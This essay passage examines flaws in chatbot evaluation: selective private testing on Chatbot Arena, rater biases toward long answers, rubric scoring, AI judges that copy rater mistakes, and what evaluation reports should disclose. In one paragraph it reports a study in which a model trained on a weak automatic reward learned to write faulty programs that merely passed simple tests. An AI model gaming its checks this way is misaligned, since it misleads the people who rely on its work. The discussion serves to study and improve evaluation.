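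In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard now called Arena. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4 in 2025. A few companies could test versions privately and didn't have to publish the scores. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

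The Leaderboard Illusion tested how much luck affects Chatbot Arena scores by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, but a company could still have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that corresponds to the higher-scoring version winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

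Choosing the best of several versions is a normal part of development, and the chosen version may really be better. But its score will usually be too high, because the choice favours versions that were lucky as well as good. The company can fix this by testing the chosen version again with new raters and prompts and publishing only the second score. The size of the bias on the Arena is hard to estimate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

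Companies with more models on the Arena also received more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. A rising Arena score can therefore mean that a model has learned what Arena users ask and like.

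Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and felt that the Arena showed them too rarely. That gave the researchers a reason to look for unfairness, but the test with two identical models doesn't depend on their view of the Arena.

### What rubrics and AI judges inherit

One response to these problems is to replace a general preference with a rubric. For the lisinopril question, an expert might award points for advising the man to stand up slowly, for suggesting a call to the pharmacist and for not giving a wrong dose. A rater can then no longer prefer the long answer just because it looks thorough. The rubric also shows which qualities a model has improved on.

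Adding up the points can still produce a bad result, because an answer that meets nine of ten criteria but recommends a dangerous dose scores higher than a safe answer that meets eight. The expert can make a dangerous dose an automatic failure, but then has to decide which other mistakes should also be automatic failures. Experts can disagree about such choices even with a shared rubric, as the three psychiatrists did when they scored replies about mental health.

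An AI judge is cheaper than human raters and can read every response to the end. But teams usually check such a judge by how often it agrees with people, so it can repeat their mistakes. Suppose raters choose correctly on 80 of 100 pairs and pick a longer, worse response on the other 20. A judge that is always right would agree with them on only 80 pairs, while one that copies all their choices would agree on 100. A team that selects judges by agreement would therefore choose the one that repeats the raters' mistakes about longer responses.

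In the programming experiment from Wen and colleagues, evaluators mostly judged programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers built an automatic reward that checked whether a program passed two simple tests. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness, as determined by the full set of tests, had a correlation of only 0.49. By the standard of human agreement, the automatic reward was therefore a better judge than the full set of tests, but a model trained on it learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

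ArenaHard has a similar weakness. It uses an AI judge, and its results have a 98.6% correlation with those of Chatbot Arena, so a model trained on Arena data can double its ArenaHard win rate without improving much at anything else.

An AI judge can also make a biased result look precise. With 100,000 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is 0.3 points, even if the judge's bias toward long answers has shifted the result by five points. Faulty ratings can be hard to detect from a reward model's accuracy, which Wu found drops only slightly when a moderate share of the labels are wrong.

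Teams can correct part of the bias with a sample of human ratings. Suppose an AI judge prefers A on 58% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, the judge again prefers A 58% of the time, while human raters prefer it 54% of the time. The team subtracts the four-point difference and reports 54%. If the judge and the raters disagree on a fifth of those 500 pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 4.0 points, compared with 4.4 for the human ratings alone. The improvement is small because the team still has to estimate the judge's bias from only 500 pairs.

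This correction brings the result closer to what raters would have said, including their mistakes. To correct for mistakes about drug doses, the team would need a sample checked by pharmacists. The people labelling the sample also mustn't see the AI's verdict first, or their labels may become more like it, as they did in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

Rubrics and AI judges help most where experts can agree on what a good answer contains. For example, they can check a thousand answers for a wrong dose more reliably than hurried raters can, but they are less helpful for judging whether an answer is kind.

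### What only people can judge

Some qualities depend entirely on how people respond. An explanation is clear if its readers understand it, and a poem is funny if it makes readers laugh. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, most exchanges were about recommendations, emotional questions, politics or morals, and relatively few depended on facts. A test that counted only factual errors would miss most of what those users wanted.

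Human comparisons can also reveal what people are likely to use, provided the test resembles real use. Despite its problems, the Arena has some of the right features. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out, people write their own prompts and don't know which model gave which answer, so a developer's reputation can't sway them. If customers of a travel website consistently choose one model's itineraries in a blind comparison, the company has good reason to expect them to use that model more. A test with hired raters and invented prompts would be weaker evidence of what customers will use.

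Rater scores predict a model's immediate usefulness better than its lasting benefit. A team can narrow the gap by asking users again later. Someone who has tried a suggested itinerary knows whether the museum was open, and a worried relative who asked about lisinopril knows a week later whether the advice helped. Such ratings take longer to collect, and people with bad experiences may not come back to give them.

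The GPT-4o episode also supports the use of human judgement. People who had spent time with the model warned that something was wrong before any automated test detected it. OpenAI gave their warning less weight than the numerical evidence it had from other human feedback.

### What to disclose

A reader can't tell from "55% preferred A" which of these problems apply. A report of a human evaluation should include:

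- How many raters took part, how many ratings each gave, how the company recruited them and what they knew about the subject. The published data should give each rater an anonymous ID, because without one nobody else can calculate a margin that allows for differences between raters.
- What raters earned, how long they had, what could get their work rejected and whether they could use AI.
- The exact question and answer options, including how many ratings were ties.
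- Where the prompts came from, how many there were and how the result differed between topics.
- Which model versions took part, with their settings and typical response lengths, and the scores of every other version the company tested. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish all such scores permanently.
- How many ratings the team removed, why, and what the result was before it removed them.
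- The margin of error, calculated in a way that allows for repeated raters and repeated prompts.
- How raters did on test questions and repeated pairs, and what experts found when they checked a sample of the winning answers for mistakes.
- Who ran the evaluation and who paid for it. Scale AI, for instance, sells ratings to developers and also publishes a leaderboard.

Some of this may be commercially sensitive, and a company has good reason to keep test prompts private so that nobody trains on them. It can still describe how it chose the prompts and let an outside auditor see whatever it doesn't publish.

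A fair summary of the invented comparison might be that 20 freelance raters with five minutes per pair chose A in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, with a margin of 7.7 points. It would also include the facts that A was the best of 27 versions, that its answers were usually longer, and that B won 205 of the 300 medical comparisons. A travel website might still try A based on that summary, but a pharmacy would have no reason to.
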